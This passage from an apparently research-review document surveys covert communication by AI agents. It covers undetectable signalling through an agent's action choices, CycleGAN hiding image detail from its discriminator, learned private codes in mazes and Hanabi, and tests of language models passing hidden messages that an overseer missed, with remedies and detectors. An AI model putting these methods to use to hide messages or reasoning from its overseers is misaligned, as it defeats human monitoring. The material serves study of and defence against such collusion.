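| 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.95 | left / right | left / right |
| 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.15 | right / left | left / left |
| 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.45 | right / left | right / left |

The two points are always half a circle apart. Under the 50–50 policy, left and right also take up half the circle each, so the two messages always produce different actions. If Bob knows that the shift was 0.40 and sees a move to the right, he can tell that the bit is 0. Willy doesn't know the shift, so for any single action, left and right are equally likely to him whichever bit Alice is sending.

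Under the 90–10 policy, right takes up only a tenth of the circle. The two messages lead to different actions only if one of the two points lands there, which happens 20 per cent of the time (0.1 + 0.1). Otherwise, both messages lead to the same action and Bob learns nothing. He therefore needs five steps on average to learn the bit, and there is an 11 per cent chance that he still doesn't know it after ten. The action that reveals the bit is often left, the more common one. With a shift of 0.70, for example, a move to the left means 1, because the agent would have moved right to send a 0.

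A one-bit message uses only part of this policy's capacity. A longer message has many possible values, and their points are spread around the circle, so almost any shift puts about a tenth of them in the stretch for right. Each step can then carry nearly 0.47 bits, the full entropy of a 90–10 choice, until only a few possible values remain.

If the environment is unreliable, Bob becomes certain more gradually. Suppose the agent slips and goes the wrong way one time in five. Under the 50–50 policy, the first move raises Bob's probability for the message it supports from 50 to 80 per cent. A second move supporting the same message raises it to 94 per cent, and a third to 98 per cent.

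Text steganography uses a similar shift. *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* describes a method by Ding and colleagues in which the sender uses a shared random number to pick each word. To send 0, the sender uses the number as it is, and to send 1, the sender first moves it halfway round the circle. The word carries the bit only if the two numbers would pick different words, so the method is limited when one word is very likely, as the agent is under the 90–10 policy.

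### What the researchers proved and tested

In the first of their two theorems, Chen and Gündüz proved that for every message and after every history, the agent takes each action with exactly the probability its normal policy gives it. If you turn a circle by a random amount, any point on it is equally likely to end up anywhere, so it lands in an action's stretch with a probability equal to the stretch's length, which is the action's normal probability. The random amount must be uniform, new at every step, and independent of the message and everything that has happened.

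Each whole trajectory is therefore as likely as it would be without a message, so Cachin's relative entropy is zero. This requires Alice and Bob to share truly random numbers. If they generate the numbers from a short key, as Chen and Gündüz suggest, they have only the computational security that Hopper and colleagues defined, which depends on the quality of the generator.

The second theorem concerns reliability. As the trajectory gets longer, Bob's probability for the true message approaches 1, and his chance of a wrong answer approaches zero. It rests on two assumptions:

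- Under the normal policy, the agent can eventually get from any state to any other.
- In at least one state, the policy really does choose at random, and any two of the actions it might take there lead to new states with different probabilities.

Without the second, Bob might never see any effect of the agent's choices. The theorem doesn't specify how long he has to wait, so that has to be measured in experiments.

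The researchers used three simulated environments: a slippery frozen lake with 64 states and four actions, a taxi service with 500 states and six actions, and a battery with 1,000 states and five actions. The battery charged and discharged as demand and electricity prices changed, and it carried out the intended action only 80 per cent of the time.

The test of the first theorem sent each of the eight possible 3-bit messages in runs of 20 steps, with two policies per environment. It measured the total variation distance between the message-carrying actions and those of the normal policy. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in action probability, averaged over states, and runs from 0 for identical behaviour to 1 for no overlap.

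| Environment | Distance from the normal policy |
|---|---|
| Taxi | 0.006 to 0.009 |
| Frozen lake | 0.009 to 0.015 |
| Battery | 0.023 to 0.030 |

The theorem implies a distance of zero, so these small values are probably sampling error. The battery has the most states, so it would have had the fewest observations of each. Under one of its policies, all eight messages gave the same value, 0.023, but if the messages had been changing the behaviour, you would expect some to change it more than others. The agent's average reward was also nearly the same whichever message it was sending.

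After about 40 to 50 steps, Bob's accuracy approached 100 per cent for every message length tested. He generally did better when the policy was more random and worse when the environment was more random. The scheme also worked when Alice and Bob had only an estimate, based on past data, of how the environment behaves. When the estimate was poor, Bob needed longer trajectories, but his accuracy still approached 100 per cent.

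### Where the guarantee stops

If a policy always takes the same action in a given state, that action fills the whole circle, so every message produces the same behaviour. A chess engine that repeats its search exactly is one example.

The sender usually needs the exact probabilities of normal behaviour. A program can often read them from its own policy, but a human chess player has no list of them. Hopper and colleagues' method needs only samples, and *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) describes perfectly secure systems for covers whose probabilities are unknown. In these systems, the sender only has to know a limit on how many previous symbols can influence the next. The paper shows that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. The number of hidden bits per symbol approaches the cover's entropy as the blocks of symbols get longer.

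Willy also needs to know what normal behaviour looks like, and he may know less about it than Alice does. But if he knows more, the theorems don't guarantee that her signal will go undetected. An agent that perfectly imitates a policy can still look suspicious if nobody would expect it to have that policy, just as a prisoner would look suspicious sending random bits.

The shared numbers must also be fresh. If the generator restarts with the same seed at the beginning of every run, an agent that starts in the same state with the same watermark will have the same shift and message point, and will therefore take the same first action. Willy will see a supposedly random agent open every run identically. Alice and Bob must also stay synchronized, because if Bob loses count he will apply each shift to the wrong action.

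### Paying for a random policy

An agent that only maximises reward often has no need to act randomly. In the kind of environment that *Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (Wu, Chen and Gündüz, 2025) studies, at least one deterministic policy always earns as much reward as any other policy. An agent that follows such a policy has to give up some reward to send a signal, unless several actions are equally good.

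As an example of the exchange, suppose the agent plays the one-move game with rewards of 4, 3 and 0 many times, never takes the worst action, and lets Bob see what it does.

| How often it takes the 3 | Average reward | Most bits per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 4.00 | 0 |
| 1% | 3.99 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 3.90 | 0.47 |
| 25% | 3.75 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 3.50 | 1.00 |

Giving up the first hundredth of a point adds 0.08 bits, while going from 25 to 50 per cent loses a quarter of a point and adds only 0.19 bits. Centipawn losses in chess followed a similar pattern, with the first bit requiring a much smaller loss than the third.

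Wu and colleagues proved that this holds in general. They treated the environment as a communication channel whose input is the action and whose output is the next state. Its capacity is the largest possible value of *I*(*X*; *S*⁺ | *S*), the information that the next state *S*⁺ gives about the action *X* once Bob knows the current state *S*. This capacity is a concave function of the minimum average reward required of the agent. Starting from the highest reward, the agent therefore gains the most capacity from the first small reduction in reward, and less from each further reduction of the same size.

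The researchers also trained neural networks to send messages in practice, with a system called Act2Comm. The encoder turns a message into a plan that lists, for each coming step, an action for every state the agent might be in. The decoder reads the message from the states that follow. Training balances correct decoding against staying close to a target policy. When the researchers gave priority to staying close to the target, and the target was the best deterministic policy, every message produced the same plan. Half of the decoded bits were then wrong, the same error rate as random guessing.

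In a ball-catching game with 27 states and three actions, the best reward was 1.66. Act2Comm sent one bit every five steps without error while earning a reward of 1.5, about 10 per cent below the best. Allowing one wrong bit in 10,000 raised the reward to 1.6. Adding noise to the game lowered the rate at which the agent could send bits with the same reliability.

Act2Comm keeps to its target policy only on average over messages, so it shares MEME's weakness when Alice repeats a message. Chen and Gündüz's scheme avoids this weakness and loses no reward, but that is because it starts with a policy that someone has already made random. MEME's players had earned a bonus for unpredictability before they received any message, and the message then left their average behaviour unchanged. If Willy expected players trained only to win, their unpredictability might make him suspicious. He could not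 have noticed it from their scores, because at the right temperature they still played Cartpole and Pong perfectly.

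## Why did an image-translation network hide information nobody asked it to hide?

MEME and Act2Comm were designed to carry messages, but CycleGAN was not. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as a way to turn one kind of picture into another, such as horses into zebras or aerial photographs into street maps. Later that year, other researchers found that its maps contained details of the photographs that were invisible to the eye.

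### Four networks and a penalty

Earlier image-translation programs usually learned from matched pairs, such as a photograph and a map of the same place. These pairs are expensive to collect, and some don't exist, such as a photograph of a horse and an identical one with a zebra in its place. CycleGAN needs only a collection of each kind of picture.

The system has two generators, neural networks that produce images. One turns photographs into maps, and the other turns maps into photographs. Each generator is trained against a discriminator. The map discriminator learns to tell real maps from generated ones, while the map generator learns to produce maps that the discriminator classifies as real. The photograph discriminator does the same for photographs.

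This contest teaches the first generator what maps look like, but not which map belongs to which photograph. A convincing map of the wrong town would pass. Zhu and colleagues therefore added a test that human translators use: translate a sentence into French, translate it back, and compare the result with the original. If *G* turns a photograph *x* into a map and *F* turns a map *y* into a photograph, the penalty is the average of

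‖*F*(*G*(*x*)) − *x*‖₁ + ‖*G*(*F*(*y*)) − *y*‖₁,

where ‖ ‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between two images, pixel by pixel. Training adjusts both generators to reduce this penalty, multiplied by 10, plus the penalties for failing to fool the discriminators.

Zhu and colleagues noted that each round trip amounts to an autoencoder, a system that converts its input into an intermediate form and then restores it. Unusually, the intermediate form here has to look like a picture of the other kind.

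### What a map leaves out

A map may show a roof as plain grey whatever is on top of it, so many different photographs can have the same correct map. The map alone isn't enough to identify the original photograph, but the network still incurs the penalty unless it reproduces that photograph.

A spot on a white roof might be black in half of the photographs and white in the other half. If the map is the same grey in both cases, the second generator has to guess. With black as 0 and white as 1, a guess of *g* is wrong by *g* half the time and by 1 − *g* the other half, so the average error is 0.5 whatever the guess. But if the first generator uses grey level 200 for a white spot and 201 for a black one, the second can get every spot right, which reduces the error to zero. To prevent this, the discriminator would have to react to a difference of one grey level out of 256.

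An image has plenty of room for such differences. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 colour values. Choosing between two neighbouring levels for each value could encode about 25 kilobytes, enough for a compressed photograph of the same dimensions.

The discriminator is also poorly suited to detecting the hidden information. Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019) point out in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* that the discriminator never receives a real and a generated image with the same content, so it has to learn what the whole collection of images looks like.

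### The dots on the roof

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained the system on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. They then used it to convert a photograph from outside the training set into a map and back again. The result was almost identical to the original photograph. It exactly reproduced a pattern of black dots on a white roof, although the roof looked solid grey on the map. They got the same result with nearly every photograph they tried, and with other sets of images.

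They looked for the missing detail with a standard technique that increases the contrast around each pixel. This revealed a fine texture in parts of the generated map that had looked empty, while a real map treated the same way had no such texture. The signal was therefore far from perfectly secure in Cachin's sense. The naked eye and one particular discriminator missed it, but an observer who compared the generated map with real maps under higher contrast could find it.

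The second generator apparently relied on the map's fine texture much more than on the streets and buildings that a person would see. Adding random noise of about three levels in 256 to the map changed the recovered photograph almost as much as any stronger noise did, and compressing the map as a JPEG ruined the recovery. Noise that varied smoothly from pixel to pixel did little harm.

The researchers also pasted a tree onto a grass field in the photograph, made a new map and recorded how it differed from the original. They then did the same with the tree in another place. When they added both differences to the original map, the recovered photograph had both trees. This meets the earlier test for a signal, because the map changed when the hidden content changed. But each difference spread far beyond the tree's location, and adding it to an unrelated map did not reliably produce a tree, so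 the code was not a simple list of symbols.

In a final experiment, Chu and colleagues picked a photograph and an unrelated map, then gradually adjusted the map's pixels until the second generator turned it into the chosen photograph. This worked with virtually any starting map, and the altered map looked unchanged. As CycleGAN trained, smaller alterations were enough, because the second generator was becoming more sensitive to faint patterns while the first was learning to produce them. The second generator's parameters served as the shared key, and the researchers could write their own messages because they had a copy of those parameters.

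### Interfering between the generators

Slight noise destroys the signal, so an active observer placed between the two generators should keep training from relying on it. In *Reducing Steganography In Cycle-consistency GANs*, Porav, Musat and Newman (2019) used a denoiser, a network that removes faint, fine detail, in that position. They were turning daytime scenes into night-time ones to train a program that labels the parts of a scene. The program did better when trained on their images than on images from the standard CycleGAN or two other translation systems, MUNIT and DRIT.

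Bashkirova and colleagues tried two remedies. One added random noise to the intermediate image during training. The other added a "guess discriminator", which receives the original and recovered images in random order and has to identify the recovered one.

To measure how much hidden information remained, they replaced each pixel's colour with the nearest one from the limited set found in real maps, then recorded how much worse the recovered photograph became. This is a simple form of canonicalisation, which replaces equivalent outputs with one standard version. A large increase in error means the second generator had been using slight variations in shade.

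| Training method | Extra error, video-game street scenes | Extra error, aerial photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CycleGAN | 27.4 | 21.8 |
| With noise | 9.2 | 12.3 |
| With guess discriminator | 11.4 | 7.5 |

Both remedies removed much of the signal but not all of it. With the guess discriminator, for example, the system still hid road markings. The visible translations improved only a little; keeping a generator from hiding detail does not by itself teach it to recognise a car. On the street scenes, average labelling accuracy rose from 22.6 per cent to 24.0 with noise and 23.7 with the guess discriminator, while a network trained on matched pairs reached 40.4.

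### Nuclei that were not there

A hidden signal can do practical damage when the generated images are used as training data. *Focus on Content not Noise* (Utz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) used CycleGAN to turn drawings of ellipses into microscope images of cell nuclei. The drawings would then serve as labels showing another program where the nuclei were. In one severe case, the image showed a single nucleus, yet the second generator restored the whole drawing from it almost perfectly. The discriminator had not penalised the missing nuclei, because a microscope image with few nuclei looks as real as one with many. A program trained on such a pair would learn from labels for nuclei that were not in the image.

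As a remedy, the researchers filtered out the finest half of the image's detail, using the same mathematics as JPEG compression. They compared this filter with Porav's denoiser and with added noise. For each method, they trained a program on the generated images and tested it on real ones. These are the program's F1 scores in per cent, averaged over three runs. A loose match required a 50 per cent overlap between the predicted and true outlines, and a strict match 75 per cent.

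| Method | Varied images, loose | Varied images, strict | Uniform images, loose | Uniform images, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CycleGAN | 68.6 | 43.3 | 92.1 | 77.3 |
| Filter | 74.0 | 67.4 | 94.1 | 85.7 |
| Denoiser | 74.7 | 62.4 | 90.3 | 82.6 |
| Noise | 50.3 | 44.5 | 79.1 | 61.1 |

Utz and colleagues saw no hidden signal after training with the filter. The denoiser only reduced the signal, since some restored drawings still contained nuclei missing from the image. The remaining signal made little difference under the loose standard, where the two methods scored about the same. Noise also seemed to remove the signal, but it made training unstable, and scores varied enormously from run to run. The uniform images were simpler, so there was less information for the standard CycleGAN to hide and less room for the remedies to improve the results.

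### Rounding, and an open route

Rounding the values that one network passes to another also leaves less room for a hidden signal. Löhdefink and Fingscheidt (2022), in *Improving Performance of Semantic Segmentation CycleGANs by Noise Injection*, worked with a network that gives every pixel of a street photograph 20 scores, one for each class of object. A second network rebuilds the photograph from the scores. Rounding each score to one of four levels before it reached the second network raised the average overlap between predicted and true regions from 39.4 to 45.1 per cent. With random noise instead of rounding, the best result was 42.1 per cent.

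They took the improvement to mean that rounding had suppressed the hidden signal, but their other measurements cast doubt on this. The rebuilt photographs were almost as accurate with rounding as without it, scoring 25.30 decibels against 25.37. Twenty scores with four levels each can still carry 40 bits per pixel, which is more than the 24 bits in an ordinary colour pixel and far more than the 4.3 bits needed to name one of 20 classes. With just two levels per score, the overlap fell to 7.7 per cent, but the rebuilt photographs still scored 24.38 decibels. The scores apparently still held enough information to rebuild the photograph well, even though they now described the street poorly.

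Chu and colleagues had suggested a different approach, giving the map a fourth channel besides red, green and blue to hold the extra detail. *StegoGAN* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) developed a related idea to deal with place names, which appear on maps but not in satellite images. CycleGAN models could turn a map into a normal-looking satellite image and then restore the correct town names. When given a real satellite image to turn into a map, they invented names.

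StegoGAN separates the features of a map that have a counterpart in satellite images from those that don't. It puts only the matching features into the generated image and sends the rest directly to the network that restores the map, with a penalty that discourages it from sending too much this way. It also adds faint noise to the image, which destroys anything hidden there. In the published examples, unlike the other systems, StegoGAN did not add nonexistent place names or main roads to maps, or tumours to brain scans.

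### When would training reward a hidden signal?

A later stage of CycleGAN needed information about the original image. The discriminator constrained how the intermediate image could look, but it was insensitive to some changes, which left room for a hidden signal that training would reward. This can happen even when the visible translation loses no information. Bashkirova and colleagues trained CycleGAN to replace one computer-generated actor with another performing the same actions, so each image had exactly one counterpart. Recovery of the original was still about six times as sensitive to noise as it was after training with noise. That comparison is weak evidence of a hidden signal, because any network trained with noise learns to tolerate it, but adding a guess discriminator also cut the sensitivity by more than half without using noise. A hidden signal may be easier to learn than an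 accurate translation.

Training changed the generators' parameters only in whatever direction reduced the total penalty, and faint textures reduced it. "Hiding" describes the solution that training produced, and nothing in that process required either network to represent a secret or an observer. Researchers often describe the result in terms of intentions. Chu and colleagues write that the model learns to "cheat", and *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents the case as an example of collusion.

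The same conditions could arise with AI agents. Suppose developers train two agents together to repair software. The first investigates, the second makes the repair, and both earn a reward if it works. If the first agent can write whatever it likes, it can state its findings openly, and the pair would gain nothing from a code. If the format allows only a list of five files, the findings no longer fit, but the files can appear in 120 orders. The choice of order could carry up to 6.9 bits, and training would reward the pair for using it to pass on findings.

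It is less certain that training would discover such a code. A generator can change a pixel slightly, and the training method calculates how that change affects the final error. The order of a list can't be changed by a tiny amount, and the agents might learn only whether the repair worked. They could fail to develop a code, like the sender and receiver in the one-move game. CycleGAN's generators also adapted to each other throughout training, which agents from different developers would not have done.

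Dharna and colleagues describe a trained agent that made a task harder or easier for two others, with a reward that depended on the gap between their scores. It learned to make the task easier for the one that was supposed to score higher. The researchers never fully worked out how it told the two apart, but it may have used the different places they visited. Those differences could have been habits rather than signals, but rewarding agents for being identifiable gives them a reason to turn habits into signals.

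Language models can form a loop much like CycleGAN's. In a *natural language autoencoder*, one network describes a model's internal activity in words, and another reconstructs that activity from the description. The choice of words can carry extra information that helps the reconstruction. How closely the description must resemble ordinary English depends on the training. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested such a system on models with a secret word, such as "moon" or "ship", by checking whether the descriptions revealed it. This measures what a reader can learn from the text. To find out whether the wording carries anything more, the researchers could adapt Chu's noise test by rewording the description and measuring how much worse the reconstruction becomes.

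## Can agents learn a shared code, and can strangers find one?

CycleGAN's two generators could share a code because they had adapted to each other throughout training. Chang and Echizen tried to get a similar result in their maze, where Alice's choice of agent carries the message. She had two agents, one for 0 and one for 1, and Bob used a network to identify them by their routes. The researchers rewarded the agents for being easy to tell apart and let training determine the routes.

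### Two agents in a hundred mazes

Each of the 100 mazes had 8 × 8 cells and up to 16 obstacles. The start and the goal were in opposite corners, and the shortest path took 14 steps. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal and another if Bob's network recognised the agent. It lost 0.04 points for every step, 0.25 for returning to a cell and 0.75 for hitting an obstacle or a wall. A two-step detour therefore lost the agent only 0.08 points, much less than it gained if the detour led to recognition.

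The signalling agents hardly ever needed a longer route. An 8 × 8 grid without obstacles has 3,432 shortest routes between opposite corners, and most mazes probably still had several once obstacles were added. An agent trained only to reach the goal solved every maze in 14 steps. One signalling agent solved 99 mazes in an average of 14.00 steps, and the other solved 98 in an average of 14.06. Bob's network recognised the first agent on 96 per cent of its completed routes and the second on 93 per cent, making 11 mistakes in 197 routes.

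With error correction, a channel with this error rate can carry about 0.7 bits per route, while a code that used all 3,432 routes equally often could carry 11.7 bits. Training did find a code, but it carries much less information than one a person could have written down.

Chang and Echizen also played the part of an active observer by replacing some of the agents' moves with random ones.

| Chance of a random move | Average steps | First agent recognised | Second agent recognised |
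|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14 | 96% | 93% |
| 40% | 27 | 91% | 90% |
| 80% | 36 | 85% | 77% |
| 90% | 56 | 64% | 62% |

At 40 per cent, the interference nearly doubled the length of the journey but barely affected the message. At 90 per cent, about a fifth of the walks never reached the goal. An observer who scrambles moves therefore ruins the route well before he ruins the signal. He would do better to steer the agent along a different route of the same length, as on Alice's little board, though the researchers did not test this.

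### One detector that failed

For the test of secrecy, Willy knew how the agents worked and how Alice had trained them, but not the random seeds and settings that served as her key. The researchers trained other agents with arbitrary seeds and used those agents' routes to train a detector to tell signalling from ordinary behaviour. It correctly classified 98 per cent of its training routes but 54.5 per cent of 200 new ones, getting 50 of the 100 ordinary routes and 59 of the 100 signalling routes right. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

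Chang and Echizen concluded that an eavesdropper can't reliably detect the messages while the key stays secret, but their evidence shows only that the detector they tested couldn't. Its scores on old and new routes were so different that it must have mostly memorised its examples. Willy could give his own detector many more examples, since he can train as many agents as he likes. The test also used only 200 routes, so the result is compatible with a true accuracy from about 48 to 61 per cent. A detector that was right 60 per cent of the time would be of little use on one route, but a majority vote over 65 routes would be right about 95 per cent of the time, provided its mistakes were independent.

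*Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) points out that detectability depends on how far signalling behaviour differs from innocent behaviour. Here, some difference is unavoidable. After training, every agent always takes the action it rates highest, so it follows the same route each time it crosses the same maze. Alice's two agents must follow different routes so that Bob can tell them apart. At most one of them can therefore match the route of any particular ordinary agent, and in one maze, one of them did. But Willy could become suspicious without using a neural network if he saw Alice cross the same maze by two different routes.

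### Private codes in Hanabi

The maze agents earned points for being recognisable, but agents in the cooperative card game Hanabi develop codes because codes help them win. Players see their partners' cards but not their own. The cards come in five colours, numbered 1 to 5, and the team tries to build up each colour in order, for a maximum of 25 points. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points out every matching card in a partner's hand. Hints are limited, and the third misplayed card ends the game.

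A hand of five cards can allow up to ten different hints, so the choice of hint can carry a message beyond its literal meaning. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of hinting "blue" to make a partner play the first card from the left. The hint is legal, and anyone who knew only the rules would take it for ordinary information about blue cards.

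Such codes tend to fail with a new partner. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 agents with a leading method called SAD, varying the network design and the random seed. Each agent learned by self-play, controlling both players. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their training partners and 2.52 with each other. In one pairing, an agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

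### Shuffling the colours

Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and get a reward only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained together through self-play settle on one of the nine, because training lets them agree on which to pull. Two strangers who each pick one of the nine at random match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. If both instead pull the tenth lever, because it is the only one that stands out, they get 0.9 points.

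Other-play trains agents to make that choice. Instead of maximising the score with a fixed partner, it maximises

E[*J*(*π*₁, *φ*(*π*₂))],

where *J* is the average score, *π*₁ and *π*₂ are the two players' policies, and *φ* is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. In Hanabi, the relabelling shuffles the colours. When Alice hints "blue", her partner may see a hint about green in one game and yellow in the next. A rule that blue means "play your first card" would then work in only one game out of five, so training abandons it.

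The researchers tested other-play with and without an extra task, in which agents learned to predict whether each card was playable, safe to discard or unknown.

| Training method | With training partner | With separately trained partner |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Agents that gave up the arbitrary codes still did almost as well with their own partners. The extra task helped even without other-play, probably because it made agents rely more on what they knew about the cards.

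Other-play also helped with human partners. Twenty members of a board game club played one game with the best other-play agent, averaging 15.75 points, and one with a self-play agent, averaging 9.15.

Shuffling the colours removes only codes that treat one colour differently from another, so some conventions survive. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". More often, according to *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022), agents trained with other-play hint the number of a playable card, and the partner plays it without knowing its colour. A stranger has a better chance of guessing this convention.

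Another drawback of the method is that the designer has to know in advance which labels are interchangeable. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) avoided this requirement by rewarding agents for acting unpredictably during training. They proved that if this reward is large enough, training arrives at the same pair of policies from any starting point, at least when the policy is a complete table of action probabilities. Those policies treat interchangeable options alike. After training, each agent takes its most probable action.

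In Hanabi, separately trained agents scored close to perfectly together when a standard learning method included an unusually large reward of this kind. They did better than agents trained with other-play and several other specialised methods. The reward kept arbitrary codes from forming, whereas MEME used a similar reward to leave room for messages between a sender and receiver that shared a coding method and a copy of the same policy. But in Yokai, another cooperative game, a reward large enough to make all the agents alike also made them play very badly.

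Separately trained agents usually come from the same code and differ only in their random seeds, so they are still rather similar. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) used the game Yokai to test other-play agents from 11 different implementations. The agents scored 4.85 on average with partners from another implementation and 4.89 with separately trained partners from their own, a difference well within the margin of error. However, every agent had trained with other-play, so even partners from different implementations shared a training method.

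### Reading more into a hint

People who play Hanabi also use conventions. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) tests whether players' choices convey more than their literal content, without needing to know the code. Suppose the hints so far show that a card is red or blue and numbered 2 to 5. Eight unseen cards fit, and three of them could be played now. Someone who knew only this and played the card would fail five times in eight. If players fail less often than such calculations predict over many games, and nobody has rigged the shuffle or peeked, their partners' choices conveyed more than the hints' literal content. The size of the gap between the predicted and actual failure rates doesn't show how much more they conveyed.

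In 425 games from a public website, pairs of people failed 26.2 percentage points less often than predicted. When they played a card that no hint had pointed to, they failed 46 points less often than predicted. The site's community publishes its conventions, so the gap would probably be smaller for casual players. When simple rule-based programs played each other, they failed 0.6 points more often than predicted.

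A gap doesn't prove that the players used this information or had agreed on a code. A partner who prefers to point at playable cards also creates a gap, and even a stranger can work out that preference. In another set of games, people played with one of three programs, and most people played only a few games. The gap was 6.2 points with a program called Outer, which chose hints without considering how the player would interpret them, and up to 24.1 points with the other two programs, which did consider this. Two people made more than half of the moves in these games, but the difference also appeared when the researchers compared the same person's games with different programs.

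Training can control how much an agent reads into a hint. In off-belief learning, the first level of agents interprets past actions almost literally, and each later level assumes its partner acted like an agent from the previous level. Over five levels, the gap rose from 1.6 to 21.7 points.

### What looks obvious to a language model

Strangers can also use Schelling's focal points to find a code. Other-play ignores them because it treats names and labels as interchangeable. Language models can read the labels, and Aharon and colleagues found that they often agree on an obvious answer. Using an obvious choice as a signal is harder because the partners also have to agree on what it means.

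Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested this with a game called Cat & Dog. Alice sees either a cat or a dog behind a wall, and Bob has to guess which it is. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can switch a light on or off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove the wall. Either player can end the game early and take a point or less.

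If both players know that "on" means "cat", they earn 10 points every time, and the opposite code works just as well. Strangers don't know which code their partner will use. If they signal anyway and match half the time, they average zero, so they do better by removing the wall for a guaranteed 5 points.

Many models signalled anyway. Playing Alice, Gemini 3 Pro noted that neither code was better, then chose "on" for "cat". GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called "on" for "dog" the natural convention and guessed wrong. Gemini 3 Pro did well when paired with itself because it used the same code each time. Grok 4.1 Fast and two other models turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw, so the signal carried no information. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually removed the wall.

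Telling the models that they were playing with an identical copy made the results worse, even though each could have predicted the other's move from what it would do itself. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall about 75 per cent of the time to about 5 per cent, turning the light on for both animals instead. Having the same weights doesn't give two copies a shared code unless the model also has a consistent habit. More capable models weren't reliably better either. Extra reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

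Focal points worked when the labels suggested a single answer. In a tiny version of Hanabi, models wrote programs that had to match the letters A and C with the numbers 1 and 2. Programs from different models almost always paired A with 1 and C with 2. This habit worked against them in a version where the reverse pairing scored higher. Alphabetical order didn't help in Cat & Dog, because some programs matched "cat" with "on", while others treated "off" as 0 and matched "cat" with "off". The order can also change with the language, since in German the dog (*Hund*) comes before the cat (*Katze*).

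A shared instruction not to rely on arbitrary conventions made the models remove the wall consistently. The instruction has much of the same effect as shuffling colours in other-play. Its drawback was that the models kept choosing the safe option in games where partners could have worked out a convention as they played.

In full games of Hanabi, language models may play better with unfamiliar partners than self-play agents do, because they have read about the same human conventions. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models. The best scored about 15 points, while expert players score more than 20. When one Grok-3-mini agent joined a team of weaker o4-mini agents, the team's score fell between the scores of teams made up of only one of the models. SAD agents, by contrast, had lost almost all their points with unfamiliar partners. The mixed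 team's result suggests that neither model was relying on a private code, though the comparison covers only two models.

### Who else could read the code?

Agents can share a code through a key agreed in advance, training together, being copies of the same model, or a focal point. These sources differ in how much they reveal to Willy.

| Source | What the partners need | What Willy needs to read the code |
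|---|---|---|
| Prior key | A chance to agree on a secret | The key |
| Joint training | A shared training run | A copy of the agents, or enough of their games |
| Identical copies | The same model with a consistent habit | Access to that model |
| Focal point | The same idea of what is obvious | The same idea |

Chang and Echizen's system combines a prior key with joint training and identical copies. Its secrecy depends on the seeds being hard to guess, because Willy can run the same training with any seed he likes. Code words need no training, but the partners have to agree on them beforehand.

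A code that agents learn by training together can be baffling at first and still be insecure. Hu and colleagues worked out some of their agents' conventions by recording 1,000 games and counting which action followed each hint. Counting worked because no key changed a hint's meaning from one game to the next. Copies of a model have a similar weakness, because Willy can discover any habit consistent enough for a copy to rely on by querying the same model.

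Focal points are the only one of these sources available to complete strangers, but they offer the least secrecy, since whatever is obvious to Bob is probably obvious to Willy. Anderson's parity scheme shows that hidden communication can still work when Willy knows exactly where the hidden bits are, as long as only Bob can decrypt them. But Alice and Bob would still have to choose the same scheme independently. *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Rippin, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) concludes that agreeing on a compatible scheme is now the main barrier to covert communication between language-model agents.

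## Do language models pass hidden information in text that reads normally?

This question covers three claims that need separate evidence: that language models can hide information in ordinary text when asked, that training can lead them to do it unasked, and that the models people use every day do it. A model that hides a message on request may never do so unasked, and a code that emerges in a laboratory may depend on conditions that are absent from ordinary use.

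### Hiding information on request

Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, tested six models on skills that two agents would need in order to exchange hidden messages. These are the approximate scores for GPT-4, the most capable of the six.

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Naming the same random number as a copy of itself | 50% |
| Choosing the same simple code as a copy | 56% |
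| Choosing the same complex code as a copy | 16% |
| Encoding and decoding text in two standard schemes | 92% and 54% |
| Coordinating through hidden messages that an overseer missed | 26% |

GPT-4 could not carry out standard encryption without a tool, and it could compute only the smallest minimum entropy couplings. Motwani and colleagues concluded that models of the time were not capable of advanced steganography, but their abilities were improving rapidly.

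*Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) tested models available in July 2026 on three abilities. In steganographic messaging, a model hides information it already has in ordinary text. In encoded reasoning, it works through a problem in a form that others can't read but doesn't try to disguise this. Steganographic reasoning combines the two, so the model works through one problem in text that seems to be about another.

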